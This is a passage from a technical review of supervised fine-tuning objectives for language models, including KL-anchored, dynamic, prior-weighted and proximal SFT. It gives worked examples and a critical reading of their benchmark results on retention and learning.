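This is ordinary cross-entropy against a mixture of the demonstrated token and the base model's own prediction. Suppose the base model gives three tokens probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the demonstration contains the third. Plain SFT pushes the model towards (0, 0, 1). With $\lambda=1$ the target is (0.35, 0.10, 0.55), and with $\lambda=0.1$ it is (0.064, 0.018, 0.918). Both targets keep the first two tokens in their original ratio of 7 to 2.

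The penalty adds $\lambda(b-\pi_\theta)$ to the SFT push on the logits. This term is zero at the start of training, when the model still equals the base model, so it doesn't change the first update. It grows as the model moves away from the base model, and it balances the SFT push exactly at the mixture.

At that point every token still has at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of its base probability, so the divergence from the base model cannot exceed $\log(1+1/\lambda)$. This limit is 0.69 for $\lambda=1$ and 2.40 for $\lambda=0.1$. The second limit is very loose, since the big SFT step in the first section had a divergence of only 0.162.

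The order of the two distributions in the KL penalty matters. If the penalty were $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|b)$ with $\lambda=0.1$, the third token's probability would stop at 0.9996 instead of 0.918, because that divergence stays small even when the model gives almost no probability to tokens the base model used.

The mixture identity is older than language-model fine-tuning. *Empirical Evaluation of Speaker Adaptation on DNN based Acoustic Model* (2018) derives it for speech recognisers adapted to one speaker, and *Speaker Adaptation for Attention-Based End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2019) derives it for recognisers that output text one unit at a time. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) proves that the identity also holds when any other distribution replaces the base model's.

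The target also explains why a strong penalty hinders learning facts. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested four penalty strengths while teaching new knowledge to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The model learned about as well as under SFT with $\lambda=0.1$, but much less well at 0.3 and above. If the base model assigns a token almost zero probability, the target probability for that token is 0.91 at $\lambda=0.1$, 0.77 at 0.3 and 0.5 at 1. A model that matched these targets would reproduce a run of five such tokens 62%, 27% and 3% of the time, respectively.

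*SoFT* (2026) uses a different target, which raises the demonstrated token to a minimum probability and keeps the other tokens in their base proportions. With a minimum of 0.55, a demonstrated token at 0.1 rises to 0.55, as it does in the mixture with $\lambda=1$. But a demonstrated token already at 0.9 stays there, whereas the mixture would raise it to 0.95.

### Choosing the strength turn by turn

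A single $\lambda$ applies the same strength to every demonstrated token, whether the token reflects a decision or a habit of wording. *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposed privilege-guided SFT (PG-SFT), which sets the strength separately for each turn an agent takes. An agent here is a model that uses tools. In each turn, it writes some reasoning and then takes an action, such as running a command.

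The frozen base model scores every turn twice. The first time it sees the ordinary prefix and gives the demonstrated tokens probabilities $b_t$. The second time it also sees a hint about the action the turn leads to, and gives them probabilities $s_t$. The coefficient for the turn is the share of the missing probability that the hint supplies:

$$c=\frac{\sum_t\max(s_t-b_t,\,0)}{\sum_t(1-b_t)} .$$

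The target for each token in the turn is then $c$ times the demonstrated token plus $(1-c)$ times the base model's prediction without the hint. This is the same mixture as before, with $c=1/(1+\lambda)$.

For example, a turn might have three tokens with base probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, which become 0.6, 0.8 and 0.85 with the hint. The gains are 0.4, 0.3 and 0, since the third token's drop counts as 0. The base probabilities fall short of 1 by a total of 1.4, so $c$ is 0.7/1.4 = 0.5. The target probabilities are therefore 0.6, 0.75 and 0.95.

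The idea is that if a turn's text follows from its action, learning it mostly teaches the model how to carry out a decision. If the text is still surprising when the action is known, it is probably stylistic, and copying it would change the model for little benefit. One weakness is that the hint reveals the action, so a turn that consists mostly of the action will get a high coefficient almost automatically.

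In the training data for Qwen3.5-4B, the coefficient averaged about 0.35 per token, which corresponds to $\lambda\approx1.9$. Li, Liang and colleagues measured drift as the average $D_{\text{KL}}(b\|\pi_\theta)$ per token on 120 held-out trajectories. Drift was 0.0732 after SFT, 0.0431 with a fixed penalty of $\lambda=0.1$, and 0.0080 with PG-SFT. A fixed coefficient of 0.35 for every token gave 0.0057, so the reduction in drift comes from the lower average coefficient. The evidence for varying the coefficient by turn is the benchmark scores, which did differ between these two models. PSFT had the least drift, at 0.0026, but its learning rate was also fifty times lower.

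### Anchoring dynamic fine-tuning

DFT needs a restraint more than SFT does, because the tokens that the model already favours get the largest weights, become likelier and gain still more weight. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* adds the KL penalty to the DFT loss:

$$L=-\operatorname{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y)\big)\log\pi_\theta(y)+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(b\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

with $\lambda=0.05$ in the main experiments. In the three-token example the third token settles at 0.955, almost the same as the 0.957 that SFT reaches with the same penalty. What differs is the way there. The first push on a token with probability 0.01 is a hundred times smaller than under SFT.

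Zhu, Su and colleagues base the method on reward-weighted regression and its lower bound on expected reward. DFT corresponds to a particular choice of the auxiliary distribution $q$ in that bound. As training proceeds, $q$ concentrates on fewer demonstrations, which shrinks the effective amount of data and makes the bound loose again. The anchor is meant to prevent this.

The account of the feedback loop is convincing, but the framework doesn't justify using the base model as the anchor. The framework's reference distribution is the source of the data, which is usually not the base model. The penalty also loosens the bound, although Zhu, Su and colleagues state that it preserves the bound's tightness. Subtracting a non-negative penalty from a lower bound leaves a lower bound that is looser by exactly the size of the penalty.

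The experiments used LLaMA-2-7B for medical questions and Qwen2.5-7B for mathematics, with 10,000 to 100,000 training examples. The scores are percentages, averaged over three medical and five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Medical, 10,000 | Medical, 100,000 | Maths, 10,000 | Maths, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.38 | 31.38 | 12.61 | 12.61 |
| SFT | 33.37 | 35.71 | 16.73 | 19.15 |
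| SFT with KL penalty | 30.95 | 31.85 | 16.79 | 19.22 |
| DFT | 29.19 | 38.06 | 27.77 | 26.04 |
| Anchored SFT | 42.03 | 39.98 | 28.75 | 30.50 |

In mathematics, most of the gain comes from DFT. In the medical setting with 10,000 examples, the penalty alone and DFT alone each leave the model slightly worse than no training, yet together they add more than ten points. The reward-weighted argument doesn't predict an interaction of that size. Some of the baselines are also unreliable. DFT's average in that medical setting is 29.19 in one table and 25.97 in another, and SFT lowered the score of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 72.92 to 33.84, which looks more like a failed run than a fair comparison. On programming tasks, the gain over SFT was small, 27.0 against 26.4.

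Putting the base model first in the KL divergence worked better than the reverse order. The full penalty requires the base model's prediction for every token in the vocabulary, so the base model has to stay in memory. This raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes and training time by 24%. Another version uses less memory by relying on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Switching off the added matrices restores the base model, so a second copy isn't needed. This version used 41 gigabytes and scored 39.45 in the first medical setting.

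The developers of Palmyra x6, a model with 744 billion parameters, used anchored SFT with a still cheaper penalty. According to the *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), they estimated the divergence from the demonstrated token alone, as $\rho-1-\log\rho$ with $\rho=b_y/\pi_\theta(y)$, and gave it a weight of 0.1. This behaves differently from the full penalty. Differentiating it gives the demonstrated token a total weight of

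$$\pi_\theta(y)-0.1\left(1-\frac{b_y}{\pi_\theta(y)}\right).$$

If a token's base probability is 0.01, its weight falls to zero when its probability reaches about 0.011 and then turns negative, so training on a demonstration that contains the token can hardly raise its probability. If the base probability is above 0.025, the weight is always positive and the probability can rise to one. Under the full penalty, with the same coefficient of 0.1, both tokens' probabilities would rise to about 0.90 and then stop.

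### Weights from the frozen base model

Another way to break DFT's feedback loop is to compute the weights once, before training. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) does this in two ways. PriFT-prob weights each demonstrated token as DFT does, but uses the base model's probability instead of the current model's. PriFT-mass adds up the base model's probabilities for all tokens no more likely than the demonstrated one. If the sum is at least 0.5, it trains on the demonstrated token with full weight, and otherwise it skips the token.

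With base probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the sums are 1, 0.3 and 0.1, so PriFT-mass trains only on the first token. With (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), they are 1, 0.6 and 0.25, so it trains on the second token as well. PriFT-prob would give that second token a weight of only 0.35. PriFT-mass therefore still trains on reasonable tokens where the base model spreads its probability over several options, which matters when the data contain unfamiliar knowledge.

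Fixed weights also give the model a fixed target. In the earlier example, where the data and the base model both split 60/40 between two continuations, PriFT-prob's target is a 69/31 split, whereas DFT's target keeps changing during training.

Wang, Salzmann and colleagues tracked how DFT changed LLaMA-2-7B during training on 10,000 medical examples. Early in training, the correlation between the current and original probabilities of the demonstrated tokens fell to around 0.8, and the average gap between them reached about 0.18. The KL divergence from the base model rose quickly under DFT. Under both versions of PriFT it stayed far lower, close to its level under SFT. PriFT thus avoids the extra drift that DFT causes, but there is little sign that it drifts less than SFT.

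The frozen weights improved results. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PriFT-prob averaged 39.65% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 35.89% for DFT. The difference was larger for the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, 68.62% against 53.86%, which fits the idea that DFT narrows the model's range of solutions. Taking the weights from a frozen model that had trained on just 2,000 examples with DFT worked clearly worse than taking them from the untouched base model. A slowly updated average of the model in training did no better than the base model.

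The same experiments provide an outside test of anchored SFT. In medicine, with 100,000 examples, it scored 42.40, compared with 33.52 for SFT and 42.03 for PriFT-mass, so its advantage there held up. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the anchor preserved variety without raising average accuracy. Anchored SFT averaged 35.90, within 0.01 of DFT, but solved more problems at least once (60.85%).

### A cap on the inverse probability

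*Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization* (TRAPO; Su, Guan and colleagues, 2025) mixes SFT and RL within each training problem. The model first tries the problem alone. If it does badly, it receives the opening of an expert's solution and continues from there. Training applies a supervised loss to the expert's part and an RL loss to the model's own text.

SFT causes difficulty here because it is mode-covering. It minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(expert ‖ model), which becomes very large wherever the expert writes something to which the model assigns almost no probability. A model that can't represent everything the expert does therefore spreads its probability widely, including over text that neither would normally produce. Su and colleagues illustrate this with a two-peaked distribution that learns to imitate a three-peaked one. As it moves towards the missing peak, it puts probability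 in the empty region between peaks. Longer training removes most of this misplaced probability, but TRAPO samples from the model throughout training, so any that is present immediately leads to repetitive or broken answers.

Their remedy, trust-region SFT (TrSFT), starts from the SFT gradient written as $\nabla\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$ and keeps the denominator from falling below a threshold $\alpha$:

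$$\frac{\nabla\pi_\theta(y)}{\max(\pi_\theta(y),\,\alpha)}=\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\alpha}\Big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y).$$

Above the threshold this is SFT, and below it is DFT multiplied by $1/\alpha$. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives SFT everywhere and $\alpha=1$ gives DFT. As with DFT, the uncapped factor cancels in the actual update, so Su and colleagues overstate the problem when they describe it as a source of exploding gradients. The cap changes which tokens affect the update most.

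It also changes where training ends. If an expert chooses three tokens with probabilities (0.60, 0.33, 0.07), SFT reproduces all three probabilities, while DFT puts all the probability on the first token. TrSFT with $\alpha=0.1$ drops the third token and rescales the others to give (0.645, 0.355, 0), so it removes rare choices but keeps the ratio between common ones. Su and colleagues prove a general rule of this kind, but they overlook a narrow range of expert probabilities, roughly 9.1% to 10% when there is one rare token, in which training lowers that token's probability without reducing it to zero.

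On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TRAPO averaged 56.6 on five mathematics benchmarks, ahead of GRPO alone (50.4), SFT alone (50.3) and SFT followed by RL (54.3). On two general reasoning tests it scored 68.3, compared with 44.5 for SFT followed by RL. It used about 710 GPU-hours, while GRPO alone used 540 and SFT followed by RL used 1,180.

The ablation is the best evidence for the cap. The method scored 52.7 without any supervised loss, 32.3 with the ordinary SFT loss, and 56.6 with TrSFT. Of the six thresholds tested, 0.1 worked best. However, the algorithm adds the supervised and RL gradients together, and the cap shrinks the supervised one, so a smaller coefficient on ordinary SFT might also have prevented some of the collapse. The experiments also combined TrSFT with RL, so they don't establish that TrSFT preserves abilities when used alone.

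### Which of these are trust regions?

The table shows how much weight each method puts on the demonstrated token's gradient, relative to SFT. The two numerical columns give this weight at the start of training for tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9. At that point, the current, old and base models are identical, so every KL penalty has zero gradient.

| Method | Weight | At 0.01 | At 0.9 | Reference | Limits total drift? | Extra cost |
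|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1 | 1 | none | no | none |
| DFT | current probability | 0.01 | 0.9 | none | no | almost none |
| TrSFT, $\alpha=0.1$ | current probability / 0.1, at most 1 | 0.1 | 1 | none | no | almost none |
| PSFT | ratio, or 0 above 1.28 | 1 | 1 | recent copy | no, only speed | one forward pass per batch |
| PriFT-prob | base probability | 0.01 | 0.9 | base model | no | one base-model pass over the data |
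| PriFT-mass | 1 or 0 | usually 0 | 1 | base model | no | one base-model pass over the data |
| SFT with KL penalty | 1, plus a pull to the base | 1 | 1 | base model | yes, on training prefixes | full base predictions |
| Anchored SFT | current probability, plus a pull to the base | 0.01 | 0.9 | base model | yes, on training prefixes | full base predictions |
| PG-SFT, $c=0.35$ | $c$, plus a pull to the base | 0.35 | 0.35 | base model | yes, on training prefixes | full base predictions, with a second pass for hints |

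You can't tell from the starting weights which methods will stop raising a token's probability. Suppose training has raised that probability from 0.01 in the base model to 0.9. SFT and TrSFT still push the token's logit up by 0.1, DFT by 0.09 and PriFT-prob by 0.001. PriFT-prob is slow, but with enough steps it would also raise the probability to one. A KL penalty with $\lambda=1$ pushes the logit down by 0.79, and PG-SFT with a coefficient of 0.35 pushes it down by 0.54.

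A trust region is a neighbourhood of a reference policy, so DFT, TrSFT and PriFT are not trust-region methods. Despite its name, TrSFT uses a boundary that is a probability threshold under the current model and doesn't depend on how far that model has moved. PriFT has a fixed reference but uses it only to choose which tokens to emphasise.

PSFT has a reference and a limit, so it is a trust-region method in the loose sense that PPO is. Its region moves with the model, and nothing pulls a token back once it has left the region. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) addresses the same weakness in RL with a weight that turns negative outside the region and pushes the policy back in. The KL methods also pull the model back, but towards the base model. They are soft trust regions, since $\lambda$ sets how strongly distance is penalised without fixing a maximum in advance.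 None of these methods has the guarantee behind the original trust-region idea, which Qi and colleagues derived for a reward measured on the model's own answers.

Even the KL methods constrain the model only on prefixes from the fine-tuning data. If those are all about programming, the penalty never compares the two models on a poem. Small differences also accumulate along an answer. At PG-SFT's 0.0080 per token, the divergence over a 1,000-token answer would be about 8. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore argues that a limit should apply to the accumulated drift over the prefix, and should be stricter for early tokens because they affect everything after them.

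## What did the proximal method's own experiments find?

No theorem guarantees that PSFT preserves a model's earlier abilities, so the case for it depends on experiments. Zhu and colleagues report that PSFT learns a new task about as well as SFT, retains more of the model's other abilities and leaves it better prepared for later RL. Their main test supports this at the settings they chose. But a control in an appendix shows that ordinary SFT with a lower learning rate achieves most of the same retention, at least on one of the two models.

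### The main comparison

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two general assistants, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, on OpenR1-Math, a set of mathematics problems with long worked solutions. They first removed solutions of more than 8,192 tokens and those whose answers a program could not verify. They compared SFT, PSFT, SFT with a KL penalty (coefficient 0.5), and PSFT after a warm-up with ordinary SFT, training with each method for about ten passes over the data.

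The in-domain score is an average over six mathematics benchmarks, and the out-of-domain score is an average over seven others. GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA contain difficult academic questions, ARC-C covers school science, HeadQA covers healthcare, TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer. All scores are percentages, and the last column is the out-of-domain average without IFEval.

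| Model and method | Mathematics | Out of domain | IFEval | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 37.98 | 59.85 | 73.94 | 57.50 |
| Qwen, SFT | 47.99 | 57.90 | 54.42 | 58.48 |
| Qwen, SFT with KL penalty | 47.08 | 57.38 | 55.44 | 57.71 |
| Qwen, PSFT with warm-up | 48.17 | 58.53 | 55.07 | 59.10 |
| Qwen, PSFT | 46.98 | 61.26 | 73.03 | 59.29 |
| Llama, before training | 20.11 | 52.70 | 78.10 | 48.46 |
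| Llama, SFT | 36.80 | 50.49 | 33.45 | 53.33 |
| Llama, SFT with KL penalty | 34.51 | 49.31 | 34.19 | 51.84 |
| Llama, PSFT with warm-up | 38.36 | 53.48 | 33.08 | 56.88 |
| Llama, PSFT | 35.93 | 59.25 | 69.75 | 57.50 |

PSFT without a warm-up scored about one point below SFT in mathematics on each model. Out of domain, it scored 3.4 points higher on Qwen and 8.8 points higher on Llama.

IFEval accounts for about four fifths of the out-of-domain gap between PSFT and SFT on Qwen and three fifths on Llama. Without it, the gap shrinks to 0.8 points on Qwen and 4.2 on Llama. Most of what remains on Qwen comes from TruthfulQA, where PSFT scored 67.16 and SFT 63.14. On the other five tests, PSFT's average lead is less than 0.2 points. The lead on Llama is spread across more tests. PSFT beat SFT on all six that remain, by between 1.4 points on ARC-C and 7.5 on GPQA.

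The breakdown also shows that SFT did little damage to most of these abilities. SFT raised the average score excluding IFEval by 1.0 point on Qwen and 4.9 on Llama, presumably because learning to reason at length also helps with academic questions. There were exceptions, such as Llama's 5.2-point drop on GPQA, but the only large loss on both models was in following instructions, which IFEval measures.

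### Instruction following and long reasoning

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. The 25 kinds of instruction include a word limit, a ban on commas and a requirement to write only in lowercase. Many of them apply to the whole response, so a model that starts with several paragraphs of reasoning will probably break such a rule, even if the answer alone would have obeyed it.

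Zhu and colleagues used the loose version of the score, which also accepts a response that passes after the program removes its first line, last line or formatting asterisks. A response can therefore pass despite an opening such as "Sure, here it is:", but a long passage of reasoning can still make it fail. They also limited IFEval responses to 4,096 tokens, compared with 10,240 on the other tests, so a model that reasons at length could run out of tokens before it answers.

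Part of the drop in IFEval scores may therefore come from the model now writing out its reasoning. In *When Thinking Fails* (2025), 13 of 14 models scored lower on IFEval when prompted to reason step by step, with no further training. In *DecIF* (2025), models trained on data with long reasoning scored lower on IFEval than models trained without it, although they scored much higher on LiveBench, another benchmark. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found that shortening a model's reasoning improves its instruction following but makes it less accurate at mathematics.

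PSFT's advantage on IFEval is useful whether the SFT model has only acquired a habit or has lost the ability to track instructions, because someone who asks for an answer without commas wants an answer without commas. Hiding the SFT model's reasoning from the user would restore much of the loss if the problem is only a habit, but would not help if the model has lost the ability. Scoring the final answers separately would show which explanation is right.

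PSFT with a warm-up had the best mathematics score on both models, but it lost plain PSFT's advantage in instruction following, with IFEval scores about as low as SFT's. The clipped training after the warm-up did not restore that advantage. On Llama, though, PSFT with a warm-up kept 3.6 of the 4.2 points by which plain PSFT beat SFT on the other six tests. So preserving academic knowledge on Llama does not depend on the same conditions as preserving instruction following.

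The KL penalty didn't protect IFEval scores either, although its coefficient of 0.5 is several times larger than those in the anchored methods. One likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on mathematics solutions, while IFEval's tasks involve writing letters, essays and poems.

### A lower learning rate for ordinary SFT

In the main comparison, SFT used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, twenty times PSFT's. Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen with SFT at a quarter of its main-comparison rate and with PSFT at three times its usual rate.

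| Method | Learning rate | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | TruthfulQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 11.25 | 8.75 | 66.10 | 73.94 |
| SFT | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 22.08 | 23.02 | 63.14 | 54.42 |
| SFT | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 21.25 | 22.50 | 66.54 | 68.87 |
| PSFT | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 19.38 | 21.98 | 67.16 | 73.03 |
| PSFT | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 22.50 | 22.92 | 66.63 | 71.32 |

At the lower learning rate, SFT scored less than one point lower on each AIME test and 14.5 points higher on IFEval. This closed 78% of the IFEval gap between SFT and PSFT at its usual learning rate. The TruthfulQA gap fell from 4.0 points to 0.6.

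These two tests accounted for 96% of PSFT's original out-of-domain lead on Qwen. If SFT's other five scores stayed the same at the lower learning rate, its average would be about 60.5, and PSFT's lead would be 0.8 points instead of 3.4. This is only an estimate, because the control doesn't include those five tests, but it suggests that PSFT's out-of-domain lead on Qwen was mostly due to a learning rate that was too high for SFT. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) also recommends a small learning rate.

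PSFT at the higher of its two rates still beat the gentler SFT run on all four tests, though by smaller margins of 1.25 and 0.42 points on AIME, 0.09 on TruthfulQA and 2.45 on IFEval. This is the best evidence in the paper that the PSFT objective itself helps. Over the eight updates in a batch, PSFT's learning rates add up to $2.4\times10^{-5}$ at this setting, almost five times the rate of the gentler SFT run. Successive updates partly cancel, so the sum overstates how far the model moves, but it is hard to attribute PSFT's advantage here to less training. However, the two runs differ in both mini-batch size and objective, and either could be responsible.

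The control also covers only one lower learning rate and only Qwen. The larger effects were on Llama, where SFT cut the IFEval score by more than half and trailed PSFT on every other out-of-domain test. A lower learning rate might have removed those gaps too, but the paper did not test this.

### Checkpoints and noise

Zhu and colleagues chose a checkpoint (a saved version) of each model by its mathematics scores, so they compared the methods after different amounts of training. On Qwen, they chose step 700 for SFT (3.9 passes over the data, at 178 steps per pass), step 900 for SFT with the KL penalty (5.1 passes) and step 1,300 for PSFT (7.3 passes). Because they used the same benchmarks to choose the checkpoints and to evaluate them, the mathematics scores are somewhat too high for every method.

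The choice of checkpoints favored SFT in one way, because its GPQA score on Qwen fell clearly after step 700. But it may also have put SFT at a disadvantage. The chosen SFT model scored a point higher in mathematics than the chosen PSFT model, and an earlier SFT checkpoint that matched PSFT's mathematics score might have retained more. Plotting retention against mathematics scores for all the checkpoints of each method would settle this.

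The paper gives no error bars. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) showed how much error bars matter for AIME, which has 30 problems. Two of the models they tested, both starting from the same Qwen assistant, scored around 20% on AIME 2024, with standard deviations of 3.2 and 4.3 points between runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore recommend averaging over at least ten runs.

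Zhu and colleagues average AIME scores over 32 attempts, which is enough by this standard. With standard deviations like those above, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.8 to 1.1 points. SFT's 2.7-point lead over PSFT on AIME 2024 is probably real for these two models, but the faster PSFT run's 1.25-point lead over the gentler SFT run could easily be noise. This estimate covers only the sampling of answers. A second training run with the examples in a different order could shift the scores further, by an unknown amount.

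### PSFT before reinforcement learning

Developers often use SFT to prepare a model for RL. To test PSFT in this role, Zhu and colleagues took the SFT and PSFT models without a warm-up and trained each for 100 steps with GRPO. They used no KL penalty, and each step used 256 mathematics problems with eight sampled answers per problem.

| Model and starting point | Mathematics before RL | Mathematics after RL | Out of domain after RL | IFEval after RL |
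|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SFT | 47.99 | 52.40 | 59.90 | 53.89 |
| Qwen, PSFT | 46.98 | 53.31 | 64.06 | 73.73 |
| Llama, SFT | 36.80 | 40.53 | 53.19 | 31.85 |
| Llama, PSFT | 35.93 | 41.77 | 61.96 | 71.02 |

The models that started from PSFT were slightly behind in mathematics before RL. After RL they were slightly ahead on average, by 0.9 points on Qwen and 1.2 on Llama, and they led on all six mathematics benchmarks in both cases. On Llama, more than half of the average lead comes from one benchmark, Minerva.

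The SFT models scored slightly lower on IFEval after RL than before, so RL did not repair the instruction following lost during supervised training. This is unsurprising, since the RL problems were all mathematical and the reward did not encourage writing in lowercase or avoiding commas. Excluding IFEval, PSFT's out-of-domain lead after RL was 1.6 points on Qwen and 3.7 on Llama.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the mathematics result to entropy. GRPO can learn from a problem only if the sampled answers get different rewards, and a model with higher entropy tends to give more varied answers. For example, two models might each solve half of a set of problems on average. One solves each problem half the time, while the other has so little entropy that it always solves the same half and fails the rest. With eight samples per problem, the first model gets a mixture of right and wrong answers 99%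 of the time, and the second never does. GRPO can therefore improve only the first model, even though both have the same accuracy.

The training curves fit this account. During supervised training, SFT's entropy dropped sharply after each pass over the data, a sign that the model was memorising the solutions, whereas PSFT's curve was smooth. During RL, the models that started from PSFT had higher entropy throughout, improved slowly at first, and then overtook the others.

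Higher entropy helps only when it reflects variety among plausible attempts, since a model that writes random text also has high entropy. Zhu and colleagues report that at step 1,300 the PSFT model had an entropy of about 0.3 and an AIME 2024 score of nearly 20, and that the SFT model had passed through the same entropy between steps 300 and 520 with lower AIME scores. PSFT therefore seems to have had a better combination of accuracy and variety. But Zhu and colleagues didn't start RL from one of those earlier SFT checkpoints, or from the SFT model with the lower learning rate, so we can't tell whether PSFT prepares a model better for RL or whether the SFT model had been trained for too long or at too high a learning rate.

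### PSFT before preference training

Zhu and colleagues also examined the same question when the next stage is DPO on preference pairs. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model that was not yet an assistant. They first trained it on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, a dataset of ranked responses, using either SFT for five passes or PSFT for five or ten. They then applied DPO for one pass. Another language model judged the results. The scores below are win rates, corrected for answer length on AlpacaEval 2.

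| First stage | Arena-Hard before DPO | Arena-Hard after DPO | AlpacaEval 2 before DPO | AlpacaEval 2 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, five passes | 17.90 | 26.50 | 12.24 | 16.96 |
| PSFT, ten passes | 17.40 | 30.20 | 11.95 | 19.26 |
| PSFT, five passes | 11.40 | 36.40 | 11.79 | 23.29 |

PSFT with five passes looked worst after the first stage but finished best. On Arena-Hard, it trailed SFT by 6.5 points before DPO and led by 9.9 afterwards. These differences are much larger than those in the RL experiment. PSFT with ten passes finished between the other two models on both benchmarks, but slightly below SFT on the first turn of a third benchmark, MT-Bench.

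According to Zhu and colleagues, SFT makes the preferred answers so likely and the rejected ones so rare that DPO has little contrast to learn from. The logit gradient supports part of this, because it almost vanishes for a token whose probability is already close to 1. If SFT has memorised the preferred answers, DPO can hardly raise their probability any further.

But the order of the results also fits a simpler explanation, that less training on the preferred answers is better when DPO follows. Doubling the number of PSFT passes lowered the Arena-Hard score after DPO by 6.2 points. SFT with fewer passes or a lower learning rate might have gained as much as PSFT did. Wang and colleagues had found that a lower SFT learning rate improves instruction following.

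Zhu and colleagues also measured the "alignment tax", the general ability a model loses when developers train it to give answers people prefer. On tests that included school mathematics, general knowledge and science, the five-pass PSFT model largely kept its abilities before and after DPO, and did better than the SFT model. Ten passes caused some decline, which they attribute to overfitting. This is also consistent with the moving clip, which slows drift but lets it accumulate over a longer run.

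### Comparison with DFT and iw-SFT

Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen on the same mathematics data with DFT and iw-SFT, the two competing methods that change each token's weight.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | TruthfulQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.25 | 8.75 | 66.10 | 73.94 |
| DFT | 10.73 | 10.10 | 54.53 | 47.34 |
| iw-SFT | 17.64 | 20.31 | 63.67 | 43.92 |
| PSFT | 19.38 | 21.98 | 67.16 | 73.03 |

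DFT produced almost no improvement in mathematics and the largest drop on TruthfulQA. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, by contrast, DFT beat SFT by a wide margin on several models. Zhu and colleagues suggest that DFT benefits only from domain-specific signals. A more concrete explanation is that DFT gives almost no weight to words such as "wait", which are unlikely for an assistant that has never reasoned at length. The model may therefore never learn the style that the solutions depend on.

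That can't be the full explanation, because DFT also did well when trained on solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, though that training started from a model specialised in mathematics. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* also describes DFT as unstable on some tasks. The result shows that DFT can fail badly, but it isn't a reliable ranking of the methods, because Zhu and colleagues don't give the learning rates for DFT and iw-SFT. Their control shows that a fourfold change in learning rate can move SFT's IFEval score by 14.5 points.

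### Images, code and a larger model

Because good reasoning data with images are scarce and text-only data are plentiful, Zhu and colleagues trained only the language part of a vision-language model, using written solutions. They tested the model on text, geometry problems with diagrams and general questions about images, both before and after RL. They report the same pattern as for text models, with PSFT matching SFT in-domain and doing better out of domain.

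In one example from this experiment, the PSFT model could still answer without reasoning when asked, even though training had taught it to think aloud. The task was to find a side of a triangle from a diagram. When the prompt asked for a direct answer, the model wrote 14, but the correct length was 9. Without that instruction, it reasoned at length, interrupting itself with "wait" several times.

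A smaller experiment used 13,000 programming problems. Both methods learned to program, and PSFT preserved more of the model's earlier ability.

The largest model in the paper is Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, only some of which are used for each token. PSFT scored higher than SFT on AIME 2024 (61.67 to 59.89), AIME 2025 (48.38 to 46.88) and TruthfulQA (80.19 to 77.89). The gap was much larger on IFEval, where PSFT scored 88.52 and SFT scored 50.56.

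Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that PSFT is a practical tool for training at industrial scale is premature. They don't report the 30-billion-parameter model's scores before fine-tuning, so the AIME results don't show whether either method improved its mathematics. They also don't include an SFT run at a lower learning rate for that model, although lowering the rate closed most of the IFEval gap on the smaller Qwen model. They are more cautious in their limitations, where they list model scale, dataset size and the variety of the data. They also write there that they have not yet tested mixture-of-experts models, but the 30-billion-parameter model is one.

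## Does the advantage survive tests by others and tuned learning rates?

In a control experiment by Zhu and colleagues, ordinary SFT at a lower learning rate kept most of the instruction-following ability that it lost on Qwen at the higher rate. In the closest experiment by another group, PSFT again preserved earlier abilities but did not improve on the new task, and its learning rate was again far below that of the other methods.

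### PSFT on software agents

Li and colleagues, who proposed PG-SFT, fine-tuned two small open models on records of an agent working on software. They used 1,000 records for Qwen3.5-4B and 4,992 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, for which smaller samples produced no measurable difference between methods. The target test was 89 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, in which a model must resolve a reported issue in an existing program. Three other tests measured retention: science questions (GPQA), tool use over several turns (BFCL) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). The table gives the number of SWE-bench Lite tasks solved and, in the last column, the average success rate on the three retention tests.

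| Model and method | SWE-bench, of 89 | GPQA, of 198 | Tool use, of 200 | Programming, of 120 | Retention average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, before training | 54 | 151 | 111 | 60 | 60.6% |
| Qwen3.5, SFT | 59 | 133 | 100 | 48 | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.5, SFT with KL penalty | 57 | 130 | 105 | 44 | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5, PSFT | 53 | 142 | 112 | 63 | 60.1% |
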